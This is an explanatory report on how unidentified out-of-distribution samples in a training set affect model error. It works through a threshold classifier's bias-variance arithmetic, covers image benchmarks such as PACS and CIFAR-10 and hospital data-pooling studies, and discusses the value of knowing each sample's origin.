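# Can data augmentation undo the harm of out-of-distribution training samples that nobody can identify?

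## What does it mean for a training set to contain shifted samples that nobody can point to?

In supervised learning, a computer program called a model learns from a training set of labelled examples how to label new inputs. The standard theory assumes that the examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution, meaning the same pattern of which inputs occur, how often, and with which labels. Large training sets seldom satisfy this assumption because people assemble them from many sources, often without recording where each sample came from (its provenance).

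A typical case is a training set that mixes photographs and drawings under the same class names. LAION-400M consists of captioned images scraped from the web by programs, and no human sorted them by style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) estimated how many of its images are renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images, then labelled 19,000 by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At a setting strict enough for 98% precision on held-out images, the classifiers labelled 7.9% of the images, or 16 million, as renditions and 28.4% as natural images. The remaining 63.7% were ambiguous. ImageNet, an older set of about 1.3 million images checked by human annotators, still contains at least 0.4% renditions, so curation reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate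 it.

Whether the drawings matter depends on what the model is for. If a team wants it to recognise animals in photographs, the target distribution is the distribution of photographs and their labels, and each drawing in the training set is a shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), sample. For a team that wanted to recognise sketches, the photographs in the same training set would be the shifted samples.

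De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, put the setting in formal terms. The training set holds $n$ samples from a target distribution $P_t$ and $m$ samples from another distribution $P_o$. Someone who does not know this looks for the model $h$ with the smallest average loss over everything:

$$\hat e(h)=\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n+m}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

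Here $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the prediction for input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$. This is pooled training. Success, however, depends only on the target error $e_t(h)$, the probability that $h$ mislabels a fresh sample from $P_t$. Splitting the sum by origin makes the difficulty visible:

$$\hat e(h)=\frac{n}{n+m}\,\hat e_t(h)+\frac{m}{n+m}\,\hat e_o(h)$$

The terms $\hat e_t$ and $\hat e_o$ are the average losses on the target samples and the shifted samples. The contamination fraction $m/(n+m)$ therefore determines how strongly the shifted samples influence the model, and it depends on how the data happened to be collected. In one experiment, De Silva and colleagues used up to 20 shifted samples for every target sample. At that ratio, the shifted samples carry 95% of the weight in the training loss, although success is measured only on the target distribution.

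De Silva and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with photographs and sketches from PACS, a benchmark that Li, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). PACS contains 9,991 images of seven classes, each labeled by domain as a photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch. De Silva and colleagues took ten photographs each of dogs, elephants and horses as target samples and added sketches of the same animals. They could simulate unidentified samples by withholding the domain labels during training, while still knowing which images were sketches. They needed that knowledge to measure the harm.

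### Neighbouring problems that use the same words

Much of the literature on distribution shift concerns a test set that differs from the training set. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), for instance, the training data come from a source distribution and the test data from a target distribution, and the task is to bound the target error by the source error plus some measure of the distance between the two distributions. The whole training set is therefore known to be shifted, whereas a mixed training set also contains samples from the target distribution, but they are unmarked. Domain generalization, the problem for which Li and colleagues built PACS, goes further by requiring a model to work on a style absent from training. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) is closer to the mixed case because its training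 data combine upright images with images rotated by 60 degrees, but the model is tested on rotations absent from that mixture.

OOD detection, by contrast, begins after deployment. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that should reject users' selfies instead of naming a dish. OOD detection relies on the training set to define what is normal, and a contaminated training set cannot do that. The survey also covers outlier detection, which is closer to this problem because it picks odd members out of a given collection, and practitioners use it to clean datasets. But it takes the majority as normal, so with 20 shifted samples to each target sample, it would throw out the target samples.

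According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers use "out-of-distribution" only for inputs from entirely new classes, while others also include changes of style, context or domain. The term "shifted sample" covers both new classes and these other changes.

### Three kinds of shift

A sample can be shifted in ways that have little in common. Write $p$ for the target distribution and $q$ for the other one.

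In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule for labelling them stays the same: $q(x)\neq p(x)$ while $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$, in the notation of *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). De Silva and colleagues produced this shift with CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour images in ten classes. The target task was to tell birds from cats, and the shifted samples were other bird and cat pictures rotated by a fixed angle of up to 135 degrees, which doesn't change their labels. A single model could in principle label both upright and rotated animals correctly, but with limited capacity and data, learning one group may still leave it worse at the other.

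In concept shift, the rule that assigns labels to inputs changes, so $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$. In the pure case, the distribution of inputs stays the same. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, concept shift can arise where classes depend on a frame of reference. Suppose one clinic labels blood-pressure readings as high from 130 upwards and another from 140. A reading of 135 is then high at one clinic and normal at the other, and no model that uses only the reading can match both clinics' labels. Mislabelling is also a form of concept shift. If a web search for "cat" returns some dogs and the collector keeps the search word as the label, the labels from that source follow a different rule from the intended one.

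Shifted samples may also come from classes outside the task. De Silva and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and mixed them in pairs. When birds and cats are the target and ships and trucks are the shifted samples, ships are labelled as birds and trucks as cats. Web data also contain samples from outside classes, though less systematically. *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the example of a chair labelled "chihuahua" in a dataset of dog breeds, where none of the available labels is correct.

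Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, counted mislabelled images in mini-WebVision, a 50-class portion of a dataset crawled from the web. Across three random samples of 2,000 images each, an average of 70.3% had the right label, 5.3% belonged to another of the 50 classes, and 24.4% belonged to none of them. The last share ranged from about 21% to 29% between samples, so the average is approximate, but images from outside the 50 classes were clearly the more common error, by a factor of more than four. The ratio may differ in other web datasets, but this result suggests that methods that correct labels by choosing a better one from the list will fail to fix most of the mislabelled images in data of this type.

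Real collections combine all of these shifts. For *Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization with Evolving Intermediate Domain* (2021), researchers gathered over 8,000 images by entering the PACS class names into a search engine. The images varied widely in style and background. Some showed a different PACS class from the one searched for, and others showed no PACS class at all. Class proportions can also shift, but De Silva and colleagues kept them fixed, which rules out that shift as a cause of their results.

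### Bias and variance

Anything fitted to a finite sample depends partly on which examples happened to be drawn. If you estimate the average height of a town's adults by measuring ten of them, the estimate may be two centimetres too high, and another ten adults will give a different one. Variance is the spread of these estimates over repeated samples, and it shrinks as the samples get larger. Bias is the gap between the average of these estimates and the true value, and more measurements of the same kind do not close it. For example, a tape measure missing its first centimetre overstates everyone's height, however many people you measure. Similarly, each new sample of 100 photographs moves a classifier's boundary between "bird" and "cat" a little, while a systematic flaw in the data moves it in the same direction every time.

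Shifted samples affect both how much the estimate varies and where it centres. If we add ten adults from a neighbouring town where people are three centimetres taller on average, the estimate uses twenty people and varies less, but it centres 1.5 centimetres too high. With a thousand of these neighbours, it hardly varies, but it centres almost the full three centimetres too high. This is the intuition behind De Silva and colleagues' finding that a few shifted samples can lower the target error and many can raise it.

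Bias and variance do not always trade off as a model grows, although textbooks usually present larger models as having lower bias and higher variance. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, found no such trade-off as neural networks grow wider, and Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, derived cases in which both fall together once a model is large enough. These results concern model size rather than the number of shifted samples, and the example of the two towns does not depend on the number of parameters fitted.

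### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the samples. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe the usual procedure. At each training step the program picks a small batch of samples, draws a random transformation for each, and adjusts the model according to its errors on the transformed versions. For images, *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) lists flips, crops, colour changes, rotations, added noise, filters and blanked-out patches. Over many steps this amounts to minimising a loss averaged over the transformations $g$ as well as over the samples:

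$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n+m}\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\ell\big(h(g\,x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

In this form, the label $y_i$ stays the same. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) reviews mixup, a family of methods that combine several samples instead of altering one. The basic version blends two images and their labels in the same proportion.

Every transformation relies on an assumption about the task. A slightly moved cat is still a cat, as Chen and colleagues put it, so the model can safely learn to ignore the move. But a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 with the wrong label. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging over transformations lowers variance when the transformations leave the data distribution exactly unchanged. When they leave it only approximately unchanged, averaging also introduces some bias, and augmentation may not help. In their small demonstration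 on CIFAR-10, random flips and crops improved accuracy, most when they trained on half the images, which is consistent with augmentation making up for scarce data.

Augmentation is appealing for a mixed training set because it treats every sample alike, so nobody needs to know where each one came from. For the same reason, it doesn't correct mislabeled samples. Flipping an image of a ship labeled "bird" produces another image of a ship with the same wrong label.

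### Four states of knowledge

What anyone can do about shifted samples depends on what they know about them, and in practice the possibilities fall into four states.

When the origin of every sample is known, as in PACS with its style tags intact, a team can delete the drawings or keep them at a chosen weight. To do the latter, it minimises the weighted objective $\alpha\,\hat e_t(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat e_o(h)$ instead of the pooled loss. De Silva and colleagues treat knowing every sample's origin as an idealisation, and they add that choosing $\alpha$ well requires additional held-out target samples.

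More often a team can get a small trusted sample, a few hundred or a few thousand items that someone has verified as belonging to the target. *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* points out that verification can take less work than labelling, since a reviewer may be able to tell that a label is wrong without knowing the right one. Albert and colleagues, however, note that approaches borrowed from OOD detection always need at least one clean set, which they consider too restrictive when nobody knows what the noise looks like.

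Sometimes a team knows only the form of the shift. It knows that drawings have got into the training set, or that one scanner rotated its pages, but not which files are affected. That may be enough to design a targeted augmentation, which randomises the particular feature that differs misleadingly between sources. For rotated pages, that would mean random rotation. With effort and money, a team can move from one of these states of knowledge to another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues began with little more than the knowledge that LAION contained renditions, and hand labelling gave them a reference set for both styles.

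In the last state, developers only suspect that the data are mixed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) argues that if OOD data could be anything, no finite training procedure can guarantee to detect all of it after deployment. Detection inside a training set is arguably harder, because there is no clean reference to compare against. A procedure that receives only the mixed files will return the same model whether a team wants it for photographs or for sketches. Tuning the training settings is also affected, because developers normally compare settings on held-out validation data, which, as De Silva and colleagues point out, would have to come from the same mixed collection.

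## Why can a few shifted samples help while many do harm?

The trade-off in the two-towns example also appears in a classifier so simple that De Silva and colleagues can calculate its target error exactly.

### A threshold between two classes

Each input is a single number, and the two classes are equally common. In the target distribution, class 0 is normally distributed with mean $-\mu$ and class 1 with mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shifted samples follow the same distribution except that every value is higher by $\Delta$, as if they came from an instrument that reads too high.

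The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which here estimates the mean of each class, places a threshold $\hat c$ halfway between the two means, and assigns everything above $\hat c$ to class 1. The best threshold is 0 for the target distribution and $\Delta$ for the shifted one. A value between 0 and $\Delta$ is therefore more likely to belong to class 1 in the target distribution but to class 0 in the shifted one, so the example includes some concept shift.

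Now pool $n$ target samples with $m$ shifted ones, half from each class. The shifted samples make up a fraction $m/(n+m)$ of each class, so they raise both estimated means by $m\Delta/(n+m)$ on average. The threshold halfway between them moves by the same amount:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c]=\frac12\left[\left(-\mu+\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)+\left(\mu+\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)\right]=\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}$$

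Each class mean averages $(n+m)/2$ values of variance $\sigma^2$, which gives it a variance of $2\sigma^2/(n+m)$. The threshold is half the sum of two independent means, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of theirs:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat c]=\frac14\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{n+m}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n+m}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}$$

The threshold's bias is thus $\Delta$ times the contamination fraction, while its variance depends only on the total number of samples. Each additional shifted sample lowers the variance but raises the bias.

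To get from the threshold to the target error, write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and measure $\mu$ and $\Delta$ in units of $\sigma$. With a fixed threshold $c$, the classifier mislabels a fraction $\Phi(c-\mu)$ of class 1 and a fraction $\Phi(-c-\mu)$ of class 0. The threshold itself varies from one training set to the next, and averaging over that variation gives the exact expected error:

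$$e_t=\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b+\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

Here $b=m\Delta/(n+m)$ is the bias of the threshold and $v=1/(n+m)$ is its variance, both in the same units.

A second-order approximation makes the trade-off easier to see. Even a perfectly placed threshold mislabels a fraction $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ of the target distribution, because the two bell curves overlap. The error above that floor is roughly

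$$e_t-\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\approx k\left[\frac{1}{n+m}+\left(\frac{m\Delta}{(n+m)\sigma}\right)^2\right]$$

where $k$ depends only on $\mu/\sigma$ and is about 0.088 when $\mu/\sigma=0.5$. The first term in the brackets comes from variance and the second from squared bias. The first shifted samples barely affect the second term, because it contains the square of a small fraction, but they reduce the first term at once. Later the first term has little left to lose and the second dominates.

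### How large the two effects are

De Silva and colleagues plot the exact formula for $n=100$, $\mu=5$ and $\sigma=10$, so $\mu/\sigma=0.5$. The values below were calculated from that formula for this report and are not printed in their paper.

| Shifted samples $m$ | Contamination fraction | Target error, $\Delta=0.16\sigma$ | Target error, $\Delta=\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.941% | 30.94% |
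| 24 | 19% | 30.933% | 31.25% |
| 64 | 39% | 30.941% | 32.19% |
| 100 | 50% | 30.953% | 32.96% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 31.047% | 36.91% |
| without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 31.078% | approaches 37.91% |

For the smaller shift, the error is lowest near $m=24$ and returns to its starting value near $m=64$. De Silva and colleagues give 28 as the best number for this shift, but the curve is so flat there that the errors at 24 and 28 differ by about 0.0001 of a percentage point.

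The benefit is also tiny. Adding 24 shifted samples lowers the error by less than 0.01 of a percentage point, or about one mistake in 12,000 predictions. It could hardly be larger in this example, because even unlimited target data would only lower the error to 30.85%. 100 target samples are already enough to estimate a single threshold well. A neural network has far more to learn from its samples, so variance probably adds much more to its error and extra data can help it more.

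The harm can be much larger. With $\Delta=\sigma$, 100 shifted samples raise the error by two percentage points, and the increase eventually reaches about seven points.

Under the approximation, shifted samples raise the error above that of training on the target samples alone once their share of the training set exceeds $\sigma^2/(n\Delta^2)$, and they help most at half that share. For $n=100$ and $\Delta=\sigma$, the limit is 1%, or about one sample. If $\Delta$ is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt n$, the standard deviation of a threshold estimated from the target samples alone, the limit exceeds 100% and no number of shifted samples does net harm. For $n=100$, this happens when $\Delta$ is below $0.1\sigma$. The extra data then reduces the random error by more than the shift adds.

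A larger target sample therefore leaves less room for shifted data to help. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\Delta=0.16\sigma$, the permitted share drops from 39% to about 4%, and the largest possible benefit, seen as the initial dip in the curve, shrinks a hundredfold. The error still approaches 31.08% as shifted samples accumulate, but the error without them is now 30.86%, so the eventual harm grows from 0.14 to 0.22 percentage points.

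A dip can still occur with a large target sample. De Silva and colleagues find one at $n=500$ with $\mu=6$ and $\sigma=16$. A wider spread makes any given $\Delta$ smaller relative to $\sigma$, which raises the share of shifted samples that can still help.

They use the example to prove that, for some pairs of distributions, a few shifted samples lower the target error and more of them raise it above what it was with none. The theorem doesn't show how common such pairs are. They also compare the exact error with an upper bound that they derive from earlier theory by Ben-David and colleagues (2010). The bound is too loose to be informative, and in their main example it doesn't dip where the true error does.

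### The same curve in image classifiers

To test whether neural networks behave this way, De Silva and colleagues trained them on a small, fixed set of target images plus increasing numbers of shifted ones. Each larger set of shifted images contained the smaller sets. When the shifted images were rotated or blurred copies, the researchers left out copies of the target images, so no network trained on both versions of the same picture. They tested only on target images and averaged each result over ten runs.

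They used a small convolutional network with about 120,000 parameters and two wide residual networks (a standard design for image recognition) with depths of 10 and 16. Among the datasets, MNIST contains handwritten digits, DomainNet resembles PACS but has six styles and 345 classes, and CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes.

| Target task | Shifted samples | Target samples | Network | Target error as shifted samples increase |
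|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: bird or cat | Rotated birds and cats | 100 | Small convolutional; residual, depth 10 | Falls for small angles; falls, then rises for large ones |
| CIFAR-10: frog or horse | Blurred frogs and horses | 100 | Residual, depth 10 | Falls for light blur; falls, then rises for heavy blur |
| CIFAR-10: one pair of classes | Another pair of classes | 100 | Small convolutional; residual, depth 10 | Falls, then rises in the three featured combinations |
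| MNIST: ten digits | Rotated digits | 100 | Small convolutional | Falls, then rises for larger angles |
| PACS: photographs of three animals | Sketches of the same animals | 30 | Residual, depth 16 | Falls, then rises |
| DomainNet: photographs of birds or planes | The same classes in other styles | 50 | Residual, depth 16 | Similar falls and rises |
| CINIC-10: CIFAR-10 pictures, ten classes | ImageNet pictures, same classes | 100 | Residual, depth 10 | Falls throughout |

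Rotation and blur are the most informative cases, because the researchers could increase the shift gradually while keeping the pictures otherwise the same. As in the threshold example, small shifts only helped and large ones eventually did harm. The CIFAR-10 class pairs use a cruder shift, in which ships might be labeled "bird". De Silva and colleagues ran all 20 combinations of a target pair with a different shifted pair, and the three they feature show the same pattern in both networks.

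As shifted samples are added, the error can rise from its lowest point and still be below its starting value, so a rising curve does not by itself mean that a team would have been better off without them. A team deciding whether to clean its data would need to compare the error with shifted samples to the error with none. For birds and cats rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, the residual network did worse with 20 shifted samples per target sample than with fewer. De Silva and colleagues report a stronger result for the small network and a rotation of 135 degrees, where the error was higher with 50 shifted samples per target sample than with none.

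CINIC-10 is the exception: adding ImageNet pictures kept lowering the error on CIFAR-10 pictures, though more slowly than adding the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures would have. Different people collected the two sets, but both contain ordinary photographs of the same ten classes. The threshold example allows for this outcome when the shift is small, so samples from a different source are not necessarily harmful.

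All of these target sets are tiny by current standards. In a harder DomainNet task, De Silva and colleagues used five photographs of each of 40 kinds of animal and added paintings, quick drawings or sketches. Over three runs, the error fell and then rose for two of the three styles as they added more of these images. But the classifier barely worked, mislabelling about 85% of the test photographs when guessing would mislabel 97.5%.

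De Silva and colleagues also varied the number of target samples. For birds and cats mixed with ships and trucks, the error dipped and then rose with 50, 100 and 200 target images, though less clearly with 50 because the results varied a lot between runs. In three other settings (the threshold example, digits rotated by 30 degrees, and the 40 animals mixed with quick drawings), the initial dip in error faded or disappeared as the target sample grew. They suggest that with many target samples, shifted ones add bias while removing little variance, so the error can rise from the start. This matches the arithmetic for $n=1{,}000$.

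### Adding patients from other hospitals

Medicine offers a practical test because hospitals often have too few patients to train a good model and can add records from elsewhere. In the studies below, researchers knew which hospital or dataset each record came from, so they could compare models trained with and without the outside records.

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict whether a patient would die, using records from the first 24 hours of stays in intensive-care units at 12 American hospitals. Each hospital supplied data on 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

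They then added a second hospital's 1,500 patients to the first hospital's training set and tested on the first hospital again. With logistic regression, a simple linear model, adding the same hospital's data raised the AUC at one site by 0.08 and lowered it at another by 0.01. That loss is weak evidence of harm because mortality at most of these hospitals was 5% to 10%, so 400 test patients would include only about 20 to 40 deaths.

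The contrast was clearer when Shen and colleagues chose hospitals by similarity. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and measured distance by its confidence. One hospital had an AUC of 0.842 using only its own data. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, and adding data from the three farthest lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of the same size from all the other hospitals left it at 0.842. The total number of patients therefore predicted the result poorly, while distance had roughly the effect that $\Delta$ has in the threshold example.

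But distance was an imperfect guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, it had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model trained at one performed at the other, and differences in patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with it. The type of model also mattered. For a second hospital, a recurrent neural network improved slightly even with data from the three farthest hospitals.

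Shen and colleagues also found that average performance can improve while results get worse for some patients. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855 but lowered accuracy in the worst-served patient subgroup from 0.750 to 0.500. The researchers attribute this drop to the small number of patients involved.

### When the source gives away the label

Added data can also do harm in a way that the threshold example leaves out. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four public datasets of 100,000 to 243,000 images each. For each ordered pair of datasets and each of nine labels, they compared a model trained on the first dataset with one trained on both. They ran each of these 108 comparisons three times. They divided the test images into four groups, the diseased and healthy cases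 from each of the two sources, and recorded the accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

Adding the second dataset lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). When Compton and colleagues reduced the combined training set to the size of the original one, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of adding the dataset came from having more images.

Their explanation starts with differences between datasets in how common each disease is. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. A network trained on both can improve its predictions by recognising the source and predicting pneumonia less often for images from the second. That shortcut makes it miss patients with pneumonia in the second dataset and doesn't help it tell which patients are ill within either one. Recognising the source is also easy. A network could tell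 two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

In 37 of the 47 cases of harm, accuracy rose for patients the shortcut would label correctly and fell for those it would label wrongly. Compton and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the networks used the shortcut. Making the disease equally common in both sources improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases, but beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing this way also requires knowing the source of every image.

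This experiment tests the model on both hospitals, so it does not measure target error on a single one. That should favour adding the images, since they come from part of the distribution on which the model is meant to do well. But worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off between "disease" and "no disease". A network trained on data with less disease will tend to predict disease less often, so some of the decline may reflect a badly placed cut-off rather than a poorer ability to rank patients. Compton and colleagues note that Zech and colleagues (2018) found higher average accuracy and AUC when they trained on two sources and tested on both. The two results are compatible, because average performance can rise while performance on one group falls.

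Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, study a case closer to the problem of a fixed target. They wanted a model for a Canadian breast-screening programme, where only 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. To get more positive cases, they added images of abnormalities from two other collections, one of digital images from China and one of scanned film. They always tested on the same Canadian examinations.

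The AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with the Chinese images, 0.640 with the scanned film and 0.620 with both. All three declines were statistically significant, but the test treated the four views from each examination as independent, which overstated the certainty. At a fixed cut-off, the model caught 53% to 55% of suspicious images, down from 66%.

The design created an unusually strong shortcut. Every normal image came from Canada and every image from the other collections was abnormal, so the model could classify an image correctly in training from any sign of scanned film. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used the same kind of model to identify an image's collection, and it did so almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). This shows that the information was available, but not that the screening model relied on it. The sampling could also have contributed to the harm. Each training batch of 80 images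 contained exactly 20 positives, so the external cases took places that Canadian positives would otherwise have filled.

They trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, and a model that could adjust all its layers might have been harmed less by the added data. Even so, this is the clearest evidence among the hospital studies that added data can reduce performance on one fixed target. In the mixture they tested, the source almost determines the label. A mixture with normal and abnormal images from every source might do less harm.

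### Cases where more sources helped

Several recent studies found little or no harm. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) combined 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. Experts had first converted the records to a common format, which removed some of the differences between sites. Pooled training raised the average AUC across 12 prediction tasks to 0.816, from 0.810 when training at each site alone.

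The gain was small partly because each site already had plenty of data. Burkhart and colleagues found that models trained across sites helped most where local records were scarce, and that models trained only on local data became competitive at about 3,000 training examples. We would expect this if other sites' data mainly reduce variance.

*Exploring the limits of localization*, a study of kidney-injury prediction, supports the same conclusion. Training only on one centre's data was not the best strategy at any of the 23 hospitals tested. Compared with a simple method of combining models from different centres, single-centre models generally did better only at the largest hospitals, and by small margins.

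In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a Toronto study by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC for predicting death by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. *BiomechGPT* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that answers clinical questions about recordings of human movement. Adding single-camera recordings to multi-camera ones strongly improved performance on three of its ten clinical tasks and left the rest about the same.

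The same mixture can help one target and hurt another. *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* merged records from a local hospital with MIMIC, a public database from a hospital in Boston. The model became slightly worse on the MIMIC patients and clearly better on the local ones. Training on two sources can also be worse than training on the better one alone. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) trained on two datasets of eye images and tested on a third. The AUC was 0.048 lower than with the better dataset alone, though the uncertainty interval, from 0.003 to 0.092, nearly reached zero. The training data included no images from the target dataset, so the result is only indirect evidence about mixed training sets.

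Added data can therefore do harm outside small benchmarks, but this is far from typical. The harm is clearest when a sample's label can be inferred from its source. Data from other sources help most when local data are scarce. We can't tell from these studies how often unrecorded mixtures do harm, because the researchers chose which sources to combine and usually put the records into a common format first.

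When nobody knows which samples are shifted, the damage may also be hard to notice. In the threshold example with 100 target samples, $\Delta=\sigma$ and 2,000 shifted samples, the same arithmetic gives a target error of about 37.4%. But a team that held back a random part of its mixed data for testing would measure an error of about 31.2%, because about 95% of those test samples would be shifted too. That is close to the 30.9% target error it would have had without contamination.

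## How much is it worth to know which samples are shifted?

A team that knows where every training sample came from can delete the shifted samples, which removes the harm they do along with any help they give, or keep them at a chosen weight with the weighted objective:

$$\alpha\,\hat e_t(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat e_o(h)$$

As before, $\hat e_t$ and $\hat e_o$ are the average losses on the target and shifted samples, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha=1$ deletes the shifted samples, $\alpha=n/(n+m)$ gives pooled training, and $\alpha=1/2$ gives the two groups equal influence whatever their sizes. The value of knowing which samples are shifted is the difference between the target error of pooled training and the target error at the best $\alpha$, and deletion alone may achieve most of that improvement.

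### The threshold example with known origins

In the threshold example, the target samples alone give an estimate of the threshold with no bias and variance $\sigma^2/n$. The shifted samples alone give one with bias $\Delta$ and variance $\sigma^2/m$. Now average the two estimates, with weight $w$ on the shifted one, so that $w$ corresponds to $1-\alpha$. In units of $\sigma$, with $\delta=\Delta/\sigma$, the expected squared error of the result is

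$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{n}+w^2\left(\frac1m+\delta^2\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight, and putting that weight back in gives the smallest squared error:

$$w^*=\frac{1/n}{1/n+1/m+\delta^2},\qquad \text{smallest squared error}=\frac{1-w^*}{n}$$

Because $w^*$ is positive, this error is always below $1/n$, the error after deletion. It also falls as $m$ grows. Even a badly shifted sample helps a little, because a small weight $w$ lowers the variance of the target part by about $2w/n$, while the error added by the shifted estimate grows only with $w^2$.

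For $n=100$, the squared errors are:

| Shifted samples $m$ | $\delta=0.16$, pooled | $\delta=0.16$, best weight | $\delta=1$, pooled | $\delta=1$, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 24 | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0455 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0078 | 0.2550 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0221 | 0.0073 | 0.8274 | 0.0099 |
| without limit | 0.0256 | 0.0072 | 1.0000 | 0.0099 |

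When the shift is large, nearly all the value of knowing which samples are shifted comes from being able to delete them. Careful weighting improves on deletion by only 1%. When the shift is small, weighting eventually cuts the squared error by a further 28%, but this lowers the target error by only about 0.025 percentage points.

The weight doesn't have to be exact, because any positive $w$ below $2w^*$ gives a smaller squared error than deletion. With 1,000 shifted samples, that limit is 55% for $\delta=0.16$ but only 2% for $\delta=1$. Equal weights ($w=50\%$) would therefore be slightly better than deletion for the small shift, but would give about 25 times its squared error for the large one.

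*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) derives the same result for the mean of a normal distribution in any number of dimensions. The paper connects it to Stein's paradox, the finding that pulling a sample average towards an arbitrary point by the right amount lowers its expected error. Like the formula above, the paper's formula requires knowing the size of the shift. Stein's analysis allows the weight to be set from the data, but only in three or more dimensions, and a threshold has only one. Comparing the two estimates of the threshold doesn't solve this either, because with 100 target samples the difference between them has a standard error of at least 0.1, which is too coarse to measure a $\delta$ of 0.16 reliably.

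### A bound for other classifiers

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound on the target error that doesn't depend on bell curves or thresholds. In the simplified form that De Silva and colleagues use, the classifier $\hat h_\alpha$ that minimises the weighted objective satisfies, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$e_t(\hat h_\alpha)\le e_t^*+K\,r(\alpha)+2D\,(1-\alpha)$$

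Here $r(\alpha)=\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2/m+\alpha^2/n}$, $K=4\sqrt{V_H-\log\eta}$, and $D$ is a distance between the target and shifted distributions.

The first term is the target error of the best classifier in the class $H$, and no choice of $\alpha$ can give a lower error.

The second term bounds the error from having a finite sample. $V_H$ is proportional to the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A more flexible class needs more data. The factor $r(\alpha)$ is smallest in pooled training, where it equals $1/\sqrt{n+m}$, and it rises to $1/\sqrt n$ when $\alpha=1$.

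The third term bounds the bias, and it vanishes when $\alpha=1$. In the original theorem, the distance $D$ has two main parts. The first measures how far apart the target and shifted inputs are, and a team can estimate it without labels. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on target inputs and how often they disagree on shifted inputs. The second part, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of target error and shifted error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It is large when the two groups follow conflicting labelling rules.

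De Silva and colleagues then find the $\alpha$ that makes the bound smallest. With $\rho=K/(4D)$, it is

$$\alpha^*=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n\ge 4\rho^2\\[4pt] \dfrac{n}{n+m}\left(1+\sqrt{\dfrac{m^2}{4\rho^2(n+m)-nm}}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So once there are at least $4\rho^2$ target samples, the formula gives the shifted samples zero weight, however many there are. This cut-off is lower when the class of classifiers is simpler or the shifted distribution is farther from the target. Below the cut-off, the shifted samples get some weight, which grows with their number.

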